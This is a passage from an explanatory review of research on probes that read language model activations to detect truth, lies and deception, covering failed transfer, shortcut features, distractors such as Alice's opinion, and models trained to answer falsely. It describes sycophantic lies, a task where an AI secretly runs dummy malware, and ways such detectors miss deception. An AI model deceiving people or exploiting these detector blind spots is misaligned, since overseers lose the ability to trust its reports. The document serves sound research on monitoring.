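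Probes transferred reasonably well among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but much worse between these questions and biology or mathematics problems. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* describes a similar result from Orgad and colleagues, whose probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not between dissimilar ones.

Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in the probes' directions. They measured the cosine similarity between probes trained on different tasks, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks and correlated moderately with transfer (*r* = 0.59). They also trained sparse probes, in which most weights are zero. For most pairs of tasks, the positions of the non-zero weights overlapped by less than 15%.

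"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these results. A cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Each activation here contains 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so even 0.3 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The small overlap between sparse probes is also weak evidence that they detect different signals. In Roger's toy example, where three numbers in the activation carry the same signal, probes with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) share no non-zero weights but classify every text identically.

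Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. The best weighted sum of the six individual probes also did worse than that probe, even though the researchers used labels from the seventh task to choose the weights. A classifier with 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

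They also tested how this affects the choice of a threshold, aiming to approve at most 30% of wrong answers on a new task. With the default threshold, the probes approved 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in a fifth of the tests. A very cautious method of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then approved only 24% of the right answers.

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found better transfer with small neural networks trained to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would answer a question correctly. Most transfer scores between its four question-answering datasets were between 0.75 and 0.93 AUROC. Three of the four datasets contain short factual questions, and Azizian and colleagues also found good transfer between datasets of that kind. None of the four consists of mathematical word problems.

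Bhatnagar and colleagues also tested detectors that used only the question, before the model had written anything. Most of these had transfer scores between 0.72 and 0.88. These detectors can't be measuring whether the answer is true, because there is no answer yet. They are probably responding to signs that the question is difficult or unfamiliar to the model. That is useful for predicting mistakes, but such a detector would give the same score to an honest answer and a deliberate lie in response to the same question.

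### Shortcuts in the training answers

Correct and incorrect answers often differ in ways that have nothing to do with truth, such as length. A probe that learns to detect short answers will fail on a dataset where length and correctness are unrelated.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports results on RAGTruth, a dataset for detecting unsupported claims in answers based on supplied documents. The best existing detector owed most of its performance there to a spurious correlation in the data. On out-of-distribution data, every method analysed, including linear probes, performed close to chance.

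The language model can also pick up misleading associations from its own training data. For example, it might state the wrong nationality for someone because most people with that surname come from another country. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of such associations and tested detectors that rely on confidence, consistency between answers or internal probes. The associations led models to make consistent, confident errors that standard detectors missed. Better training data for the probe may not help, since the model's internal state may contain no sign of the error.

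*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* tries to remove shortcuts in the answers by changing the labels. The researchers add the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers, and the probe has to predict whether this word is the right verdict.

| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| right | True | 1 |
| right | False | 0 |
| wrong | True | 0 |
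| wrong | False | 1 |

The training set contains equal numbers of all four combinations, so short and long answers each have the label 1 half the time, even if length is strongly related to correctness. The same holds for any other feature of the question and answer, and for the added word by itself. A probe can beat chance only by combining the added word with something about the answer.

A probe can score well on contrast pairs without detecting correctness. Suppose 80% of right answers are short and 80% of wrong ones are long. A probe could predict 1 for a short answer followed by "True" or a long answer followed by "False", and 0 otherwise, and it would be right 80% of the time. This rule is an XOR, so a linear probe can follow it only if the activations already contain the combination, but a neural network can compute it. The balanced labels therefore protect linear probes better than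 non-linear ones. The paper acknowledges that its neural networks might be using such a rule.

The researchers trained probes on questions from TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained neural networks in the usual way, using the activation at an answer's last token to predict directly whether the answer is right. The table gives AUROC.

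| Model | Test set | Balanced labels, neural network | Balanced labels, best linear probe | Usual labels, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2b | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

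Neural networks trained with balanced labels beat those trained with the usual labels in five of the six tests. On TriviaQA itself, the usual labels had given better scores for Gemma and Llama. One would expect this reversal if probes trained with the usual labels exploit shortcuts specific to TriviaQA.

But the two methods also use activations from different tokens. The balanced probes use the activation at the added word, and "True" or "False" may cause the model to assess the answer in a way it otherwise wouldn't. When the researchers applied the balanced neural networks to the last token of the answer, with no added word, the AUROC was 0.70 on Gemma but statistically indistinguishable from chance on Llama and Qwen. Training a probe with the usual labels at the added word would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the token, but the paper leaves this to later work.

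Another problem with the PopQA scores is that the automatic grading counted clarifying questions as wrong answers. PopQA asks about obscure people and things, often with ambiguous names, and the models sometimes asked which one the user meant. These clarifying questions made up 22% of Llama's replies, 16% of Qwen's and 4% of Gemma's, compared with about 1% or less on TriviaQA.

In a last experiment, on Gemma, the researchers kept only the 32 most prominent directions in the TriviaQA activations and retrained the neural network on these. It retained 82% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 86% on HaluEval, but only 26% on PopQA. Much of what helped with PopQA's obscure questions lay in the discarded directions, so a researcher who looked only at TriviaQA might think the signal is simpler than it is.

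### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In grids built from question-answering datasets, subject, format and difficulty change together. Ying and colleagues used more closely matched datasets to test whether a probe for one kind of truth works on another. Four of the datasets each contain about 1,200 statements of one kind: true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, or within a work of fiction. The fifth has 4,000 examples in which an assistant judges whether a described action is wrong. They trained logistic regressions on layer 33 activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the assistant's reply.

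They also built two datasets in which the truth can conflict with the user's wishes. For the sycophancy dataset, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions to find out which answers it preferred. Then they asked again, adding a message in which a supposed expert favours one option. In a sycophantic example, the expert favours a different answer and the model switches to it. In the matching honest example, the expert favours the model's original answer and the model keeps it. The model agrees with the expert both times, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

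In the expectation-inverted dataset, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true or false statements follow. Because the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Truth by definition | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
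| Sycophantic lies | Truth by definition | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

Probes transferred well among all five kinds of truth. A shared quirk of wording could explain some of this, because Gemini-3-Pro wrote both the true and the false statements in four of the five datasets. However, transfer was also good for the moral judgements, which come from an older dataset, and this counts against the wording explanation. A wording baseline like Garg's would test that explanation directly.

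In the sycophancy dataset, the model gives an answer that contradicts its earlier one, and a probe for factual truth barely detects this. The questions are also harder than simple statements like "A triangle has three sides", which could explain part of the drop in performance. But a probe trained on the sycophancy dataset itself had an AUROC above 0.95, so the activations did differ between the two cases.

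The expectation-inverted result depends on the labels. A probe trained on this dataset learns to give false statements high scores, so it unsurprisingly ranks ordinary facts partly backwards. With training labels that follow the facts, its AUROC would have been about 0.72 instead of 0.28, because reversing the labels changes an AUROC to 1 minus its value. Jayabahu uses the same identity for the true bit and the prescribed answer. Relabelling would not help the probes trained on ordinary truth, because their AUROC would only change from 0.55 to 0.45. Under this prompt, their scores tracked neither the facts nor the user's expectations.

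Ying and colleagues suspect that training a model to be an assistant contributes to the sycophancy failure. They compared chat models with their base models, using probes trained on all the kinds of truth except the moral judgements. On sycophantic lies, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The difference also appeared in two Qwen models, but only when they penalised large weights more heavily during fitting. Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.74 would be a poor detector, so assistant training explains at most part of the failure.

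### Why failed transfer and joint training are both ambiguous

When a probe fails to transfer to another dataset, the model may still have a truth signal common to both datasets that this particular probe missed. In the worked example about negation, the probe failed because it relied too heavily on *P*, even though the general direction *G* existed.

Ying and colleagues therefore trained a single probe on all their datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset alone, including on both kinds of lie. They conclude that general truth directions exist even where probes fail to transfer between pairs of datasets.

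One direction did separate the examples in every dataset, so this conclusion is right in a narrow sense. But such a direction can exist even if the datasets share no feature. Let *t* be 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and suppose activations are (*t*, 0, 0) for facts, (0, *t*, 0) for sycophancy and (0, 0, *t*) for some third kind of text. A difference-in-means probe trained on equal numbers of facts and sycophancy examples has weights (1, 1, 0).

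| Kind of text | Activation | Joint probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | (*t*, 0, 0) | *t* |
| Sycophancy | (0, *t*, 0) | *t* |
| A third kind | (0, 0, *t*) | 0 |

The probe is perfect on both kinds of training data but useless on the third kind. It combines two unrelated signals, which its training scores don't reveal. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe only on held-out examples from datasets it had trained on. They mention that general directions may be combinations of specific ones, and they warn that a new type of deception could evade even a broadly trained detector.

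Leaving a whole dataset or task out of training is a better test. Liu and colleagues' logistic regression was 69% accurate on tasks left out of training and 79% accurate when the training data included examples from the test datasets. Broad training therefore produced a probe that worked to some extent on new tasks, but roughly a third of the 79% probe's advantage over guessing depended on training with examples from the test datasets.

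On ordinary facts, the joint probe scores true statements higher than false ones, but in the expectation-inverted dataset it has to score false statements higher after the dishonest-person prompt. A probe that does both can't be tracking literal truth throughout, so "truth direction" is a slightly misleading name for it. It may be closer to a detector of whether the reply fits the situation.

### General and specific directions

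Ying and colleagues argue that a model's truth directions range from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for only one kind of text. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. It would explain why some researchers find a universal truth direction and others find a separate one for every task.

To find the most general truth directions, the researchers trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this. The first five directions all worked well across the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a dataset about insider trading. After removing more than 20 directions that several datasets shared, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of these probes did well on their own dataset but were close to chance on the others.

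They used LEACE, which edits activations so that no linear probe can predict a chosen label from them, to look for intermediate directions, shared by some kinds of truth but not all. After erasing one kind of truth, they trained new probes on each of the remaining kinds. These probes were still accurate on the kind they were trained on, but did no better than chance on the erased kind. On the other kinds, some transferred well and others failed completely. If all the kinds had depended on a single shared direction, erasing one should have disabled every probe.

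These experiments are strong evidence against a model having only one truth direction, but weaker evidence that the specific directions represent truth. Quirks of a dataset, such as patterns in how Gemini turns true statements into false ones, would also produce a direction that predicts the label only in that dataset. Ying and colleagues list such spurious features as a limitation of their work. However, they found that pushing a model's activations along most of the specific directions made it slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

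### Predicting transfer from the angle between probes

For most pairs of datasets in the study, ordinary cosine similarity between the probes was close to zero, even for pairs with excellent transfer. Ying and colleagues got a much better match with Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to the directions in which the test data vary. For probes with weights *u* and *v*, it is

cos_Σ(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / (√(*u*ᵀΣ*u*) · √(*v*ᵀΣ*v*))

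Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose each activation has two numbers that vary independently, and the probes are *u* = (1, 1) and *v* = (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine similarity is zero, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. If the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, the covariance of the probes' scores is 9 − 1 = 8. Each probe's scores have a standard deviation of √(9 + 1) = √10, so the correlation between them is 8/10 = 0.8. The scores are similar because most of the variation in both comes from the first number. If the variances were swapped, the correlation would be −0.8, so two probes that give similar scores on one dataset can give opposing scores on another.

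For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the transferred probe and a probe trained on the test dataset. Mahalanobis cosine similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (*R*² = 0.98), and ordinary cosine similarity for 56%. This weakens the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument, which relied on ordinary cosine similarity, but it doesn't change the poor transfer scores they measured.

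The 98% figure is less surprising than it looks. When Σ is computed from the test data, the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. The probe trained on the test dataset is nearly perfect, so its scores closely match the true labels, and a transferred probe whose scores correlate with those scores will also rank the examples well.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false examples, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If the groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves, then

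AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If the best possible probe separates the groups very widely, the similarity to that probe is approximately *s*/√(4 + *s*²).

| *s* | Similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both quantities level off at a similar rate as *s* grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. In each row of the table, the AUROC is close to 0.5 plus 0.6 times the similarity. The researchers confirmed the pattern on three models and 24 datasets, which also covered gender classification and standard language tasks. *R*² was above 0.93 in every condition, while for ordinary cosine similarity it fell as low as 0.06. The match was worse (0.79) when the reference probe was a difference in means, because that method isn't designed to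 maximise separation.

Researchers can't use the measure to predict whether a probe will fail on a kind of text for which they have no labels, because they need labelled examples from the new dataset to train the reference probe. With those examples, they could measure the AUROC directly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest fitting the reference probe with an unsupervised method such as CCS. The prediction would then depend on how well that probe tracks truth. If it tracked emotional tone instead, a high similarity would show that the transferred probe did too.

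## Tests that add a competing feature or unbalance the data

A low transfer score shows that a probe has failed, but not what it was tracking instead of truth. To find out, researchers can add a feature of their own, called a distractor, to the texts. They insert one of two words, or one of two opinions, into each question at random, fit a probe, and grade its answers against both the truth and the distractor. A probe that tracks one of these perfectly will match the other about half the time. A probe that tracks neither will match each about half the time, so researchers need both grades to distinguish it from a probe that tracks the distractor.

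### Random words and Alice's opinions

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* used this design to check whether the problem described in its theorems arises in practice. The researchers tested T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which predicts text one token at a time. The questions came from film reviews (IMDb), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and topic classification (DBpedia). They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the CCS run with the lowest loss.

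Besides CCS and the top-component method, the experiments included k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. Logistic regression on the pairs served as a ceiling and worked well in all the experiments, but it was scored on its own training examples, which can overstate its accuracy.

The first experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of half the film reviews and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word in both texts of a pair. All three unsupervised methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla without these words, but adding them cut accuracy on the reviews to about 50%. The top-component method, k-means and many of the CCS runs instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

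Comparing the two texts in a pair removes the random word itself but leaves the product of that word and the final answer, a feature that depends on both. The same is true of a question's topic. In the discussion below a post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of the researchers said that unpublished plots of the activations showed such a product.

On DBpedia, however, the right answer was the most prominent direction in Chinchilla's activations and the random word came second, so the top-component method and k-means still did well. CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the random word. The instruction-tuned T5 was also less affected by the random word, although some CCS runs still learned it.

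The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review, which was randomly set to positive or negative. On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several mentions in the instruction-tuned T5. The paper notes that a probe might only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text, so the result doesn't show that the probes found a representation of her beliefs.

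The third experiment implied Alice's opinion through worked examples, in which she classified texts correctly except that she avoided the answer "company" because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS runs on Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies but remained accurate on other topics. The top-component method and k-means mostly gave the right topic. However, each text ended with a claim about what Alice says, and for texts about companies, that claim was true when it gave the wrong topic. The CCS runs that matched Alice's answers may therefore have been tracking whether the text as written was true.

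The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA and changed only the instructions before each question, without adding a distractor. Instructing Chinchilla to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths made the unsupervised probes more accurate, whether or not the instructions mentioned a professor. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that researchers have no principled way to choose the prompt that reveals a model's knowledge.

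### Normalising within clusters

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposed a fix that starts by averaging the two activations in each pair. The average keeps what the texts share, such as the word "Banana", and largely cancels what differs between them. A clustering algorithm then groups questions with similar averages. The method normalises the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster, whereas CCS normally does this across the whole dataset. Researchers can then fit CCS or the top-component method as usual.

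The table shows what this does to a number that contains only the product of the random word and the final answer.

| End of text | Original value | Usual normalisation | Within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Across the whole dataset, the "positive" texts have a mean of 0 on the competing feature, so the usual step of subtracting the mean changes nothing. In the "Banana" cluster they all have the value 1, so subtracting the cluster's mean leaves 0. The difference between true and false texts remains if about half the "positive" texts in each cluster are true.

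That condition could fail if the algorithm separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, which it might do because both texts in a pair contain the same review. Every "positive" text in the favourable cluster would then be true, and the subtraction would remove truth as well. The paper acknowledges that the method relies on the pair averages containing no information about the answer, and reports that this seems to hold in practice.

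The researchers tested six models with 50 fits per setting. The table gives accuracy on held-out film reviews for Mistral-7B, in per cent.

| Method | Random words, usual | Random words, clusters | Alice's opinion, usual | Alice's opinion, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |
| Top component | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |
| Logistic regression | 94 | – | 85 | – |

Logistic regression's high accuracy on held-out reviews suggests that the activations still contained the sentiment, and it is better evidence of this than the earlier training scores. The unsupervised methods had failed to select it. Clustering recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it barely helped the top-component method when the competing feature was Alice's opinion, and it made the probes worse on one model, Phi-2.

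On Mistral-7B, average CCS accuracy was close to chance, but only a few runs predicted Alice's opinion. Her opinion seems to have disrupted most runs without the probes learning to predict it.

The researchers could not reproduce the result about Alice's dislike of companies on any of three models. CCS was usually accurate, and the top-component method classified every company text correctly on Mistral-7B. They suggest that smaller models don't represent Alice's implied opinion prominently enough to mislead a probe. Yet the same prompt reduced Mistral-7B's own accuracy on company texts from 96% to 39%, and Llama-3-8B's from 97% to 17%. This is encouraging for unsupervised probes, because they could still identify the right topic from the activations when the model's answers were often wrong.

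Clustering does not stop accuracy from depending on the prompt. On CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes common misconceptions, the top-component method was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% with either version of the careful instructions, with or without clustering. Logistic regression was 81% accurate with all three prompts, so the instructions probably made truth more prominent without adding much information about it.

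### Maths, politics and toxic comments

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested more methods on more varied data. It used Llama 3.1 models that had not been trained as assistants, and the distractor experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model. The methods fall into four groups.

| Method | Information it uses |
|---|---|
| CCS and top component | unlabelled pairs from the target task |
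| Easy-to-hard probe | labelled number comparisons, such as whether 61 is larger than 52 |
| Bootstrapped prompting | examples in the prompt, labelled with the model's own earlier answers |
| Supervised probe and prompting | correct labels from the target task, as ceilings |

The researchers read activations at the layer where CCS did best on unmodified maths problems, and gave each unsupervised probe whichever sign produced the higher AUROC. Both choices need labels and favour the unsupervised probes, so those probes' failures are more convincing than their successes.

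The maths questions came from GSM8K, a set of word problems, and each had one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge whether the first solution was better than the second. One version of the prompt attributed the answer in a randomly chosen solution to a professor. Other versions changed the punctuation or tense of one solution.

Adding the professor's answer reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. The punctuation changes usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changes of tense by less than 2. The researchers attribute the larger effect to the professor's view being more salient to the model. In a smaller test with the professor's answer, normalising within clusters did not noticeably improve CCS or the top-component method.

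A lower score after the professor's remark isn't entirely due to a flaw in the probe. Someone who couldn't check a solution would reasonably give some weight to a professor's answer, and the model had to judge the solutions without writing out any reasoning. The professor was right only half the time, but no individual prompt revealed this.

The other distractors were already in the data. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. Every method followed leaning when the prompt asked about it, but nearly every method still matched leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt asked about accuracy. The only exceptions were ensembles built from principal components.

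Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, gave similar results. The researchers asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but for every method except bootstrapped prompting, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better. Changing the question was therefore not enough to change what most methods tracked.

The easy-to-hard probe also failed on both datasets, although it had learned from correct labels. Number comparisons have no political leaning or toxicity, so training on their labels does not penalise a probe for using either feature.

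Readers can often infer the political leaning of a LIAR statement from its words, but they may need to know an obscure voting record or budget figure to judge its accuracy. The other datasets largely avoid this problem. A model with 8 billion parameters may not know many of these facts, in which case its low accuracy would partly reflect missing knowledge. That wouldn't explain why the probes followed political leaning instead.

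### Whether the distractors are too artificial

Farquhar and colleagues argue that the early results matter even though nobody adds "Banana" to real questions, because researchers don't always know which distractors their data contain. For example, a dataset might happen to contain only questions that begin with "What" or "Why", and a probe could learn that pattern.

The 2026 results weaken the objection. Political leaning occurs naturally in political statements, and emotional tone occurs naturally in COPA's cause-and-effect questions, where CCS had also failed. But punctuation and tense had only small effects, so not every extra feature is dangerous. Style may matter more when it changes between training and testing. Jayabahu cites Kumar (2026), who found that under standard training, a change of style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance performance.

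Random assignment also makes a distractor easier to notice than it would be in ordinary data. If Alice were right 80% of the time, a probe that followed her opinion perfectly would be 80% accurate, and a researcher might mistake it for a fairly good truth probe.

Schouten and Bloem's method, which needs no labels, ranks directions by how consistently the two texts in each pair fall on opposite sides. On Amazon reviews, one direction clearly stood out, as it should if the pairs isolated a single feature. The ranking was flatter on COPA and on other datasets where CCS gave unreliable results. A flatter ranking can warn researchers of a competing feature, but it doesn't show which direction represents truth.

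### Competing features in supervised probes

A probe trained on labelled data can still learn a competing feature instead of truth if the two agree throughout that data. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing linear probes for truth, lies or deception on three datasets in which another feature conflicts with truth.

| Competing feature | How the test sets it against truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | examples in the prompt give wrong answers because a scoring rule rewards them, so the model expects another wrong answer |
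| A persona's belief | the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but may not say so |
| Obeying an instruction | the prompt asks for square brackets, and only the wrong answer uses them |

All eight probes failed at least one test. This design is harsher than random assignment because a probe that tracks the competing feature ranks false answers above true ones, whereas under random assignment it would score near chance.

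The researchers then trained a linear probe on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. Its success on the instruction test is unsurprising because the training data addressed that problem. The other two successes are more informative because they suggest that separating truth from one competing feature can help separate it from others.

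### Unbalanced training sets

Someone looking for rare rule-breaking by an AI system will mostly have examples of acceptable behaviour, and contrast pairs don't work well with such data. Let *r* be 1 when the right answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No", and suppose one number in the activation after "Yes" equals *r*. If a fraction *q* of the questions have the answer "Yes", this number has a mean of 2*q* − 1. Normalisation subtracts that mean and leaves a variance of

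1 − (2*q* − 1)² = 4*q*(1 − *q*)

| Questions with the answer "Yes" | Value when "Yes" is right | Value when "Yes" is wrong | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

When 99% of the "Yes" texts are true, truth has one twenty-fifth of the variance it has in balanced data, so other features can more easily become the most prominent. When all of them are true, normalisation removes truth along with the effect of the word "Yes". Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues make a similar argument in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a post about the 2026 experiments.

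Compared with training on balanced data, CCS and the top-component method performed much worse after training on only correct maths solutions, but as well or better after training on only incorrect ones. By the reasoning above, both kinds of training set should be equally bad. Perhaps the model represents some incorrect solutions as more clearly wrong than others, which would leave some truth-related variation after normalisation. The experiments don't test this explanation.

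A second task used sequences of ten computer commands, in which an AI system either did only its assigned job or also secretly downloaded and ran dummy malware. The training data from this task were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The easy-to-hard probe trained on number comparisons instead, so this imbalance couldn't affect it. At 99% and 100%, it was the only probe with an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67, compared with 0.75 for CCS trained on balanced data.

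Unsupervised methods performed poorly on this task even with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so length could interfere with a probe but couldn't help it much. However, a probe could gain some accuracy by detecting the style of a weaker model, which had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones.

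### Questions with no factual answer

A good probe should also indicate uncertainty when a question has no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low ones for incorrect solutions and intermediate ones for the political claims.

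They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the variance in all the scores that comes from differences among the maths scores. If *G* is the set of maths scores and *P* the set of political scores, and the two count equally, this is

½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(mean of *G* − mean of *P*)²]

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | all 0 | 100% |
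| −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 | 50% |
| 1 and 3 | −3 and −1 | 10% |

In the second row, the probe is as confident about politics as about maths. In the third, it mainly separates the two subjects.

With the 70-billion-parameter Llama as the judge, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting did well on maths but came to label all politically liberal answers as correct, so its confidence on the political claims was misplaced.

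The supervised probe gave the desired pattern, but the researchers had trained it to output 0.5 for political claims, whereas they had trained the easy-to-hard probe only on statements that were clearly true or false. They also acknowledge that mixing such different subjects is unrealistic and probably led some methods to separate the subjects. Difficult questions within one subject would be a fairer test of whether a probe's confidence is useful.

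### Ensembles and mixed methods

A less prominent direction might represent truth even if the most prominent one doesn't, so Canavan and colleagues combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes. The probes used either random directions or the leading principal components of the pair differences.

The probes were weighted in two ways. Consensus weighting adds probes one at a time, reversing any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half the examples. The other method weights each probe in proportion to e^((*a* − 0.5)/0.1), where *a* is its AUROC on the labelled number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore gets about 55 times as much weight as one with 0.5.

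Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that followed accuracy more than political leaning on LIAR, but they did not avoid the competing feature on Civil Comments. A consensus may be unreliable when many of the probes respond to the same distractor. A good score on number comparisons can't show that a probe ignores a feature those comparisons lack.

The researchers also trained one probe on a weighted sum of two losses, the CCS loss on the target task and a supervised loss on the number comparisons. The CCS loss was meant to find prominent features of the target task, and the supervised loss was meant to exclude those unrelated to truth. Like the ensembles, this mixed probe sometimes did better than its component methods, but not reliably across the tests. The researchers also tried rescaling the probes in an ensemble so that no single direction dominated, but this lowered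 accuracy on the maths problems with the professor.

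## Tests on models trained to give false answers

Most of the tests so far changed the text a model reads. Researchers can also change the model itself by training it to answer truthfully in one context and falsely in another. They then know the true answer to every question, the false answer the model was trained to give, and the part of the prompt that determines which one it should give. Researchers have much less control when they study a model's ordinary mistakes, because the model may answer wrongly only because it never learned the right answer.

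### Alice and Bob

In the main early study of this kind, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and follow a fixed false rule when the name is "Bob". They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions, each with its own false rule, and fine-tuned eight base models on each set separately. The resulting 96 models ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

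| Question | When Bob says yes |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | the city is in the Eastern Hemisphere |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | it is the region's largest city |
| Is this review positive? | it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

Bob accepts 37 + 15 = 62 and rejects 37 + 15 = 52. His rules imitate plausible mistakes, so he is often right. For example, treating the largest city in a region as its capital frequently gives the correct answer.

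Mallen and colleagues trained seven kinds of linear probe on Alice prompts, where the model's output is usually correct, and tested them on Bob prompts, where it is often wrong. A probe can pass this test only if the model's activations on Bob prompts contain the correct answer as well as Bob's answer.

In the middle layers, the probes usually found the correct answer, even on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob prompts also tended to keep predicting them on Alice prompts, even though the model was answering those correctly. Mallen and colleagues call this context-independent knowledge, meaning that a representation of one character's answers persists when the model is answering as the other.

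The reverse result makes the main one harder to interpret, because if a model keeps track of what Bob would say when Bob is absent, a probe that works on Bob prompts may be detecting what Alice would say. Alice's answers always match the truth in these data, so we can't tell which of the two the probe detects. In practice, the people who label the training questions would take Alice's place, and they are sometimes wrong. A probe that detected their opinions would have the same fault as the reporter that Christiano and colleagues warned about, which gives the answer a human would reach.

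### How much of the gap a probe recovers

A probe that perfectly matched Bob's answers would have an AUROC above 0 against the truth, because Bob answers many questions correctly.

| City | In the Northern Hemisphere? | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | yes |
| New York | yes | no |
| Sydney | no | yes |
| Rio de Janeiro | no | no |

Suppose a probe gives a city a score of 1 when Bob says yes and 0 when he says no. There are four ways to pair a northern city with a southern one. The probe ranks one pair correctly (Paris above Rio de Janeiro), ranks one backwards (New York below Sydney) and ties the other two, so its AUROC is 0.5. On New York and Sydney alone, the two cities that Bob gets wrong, its AUROC would be 0.

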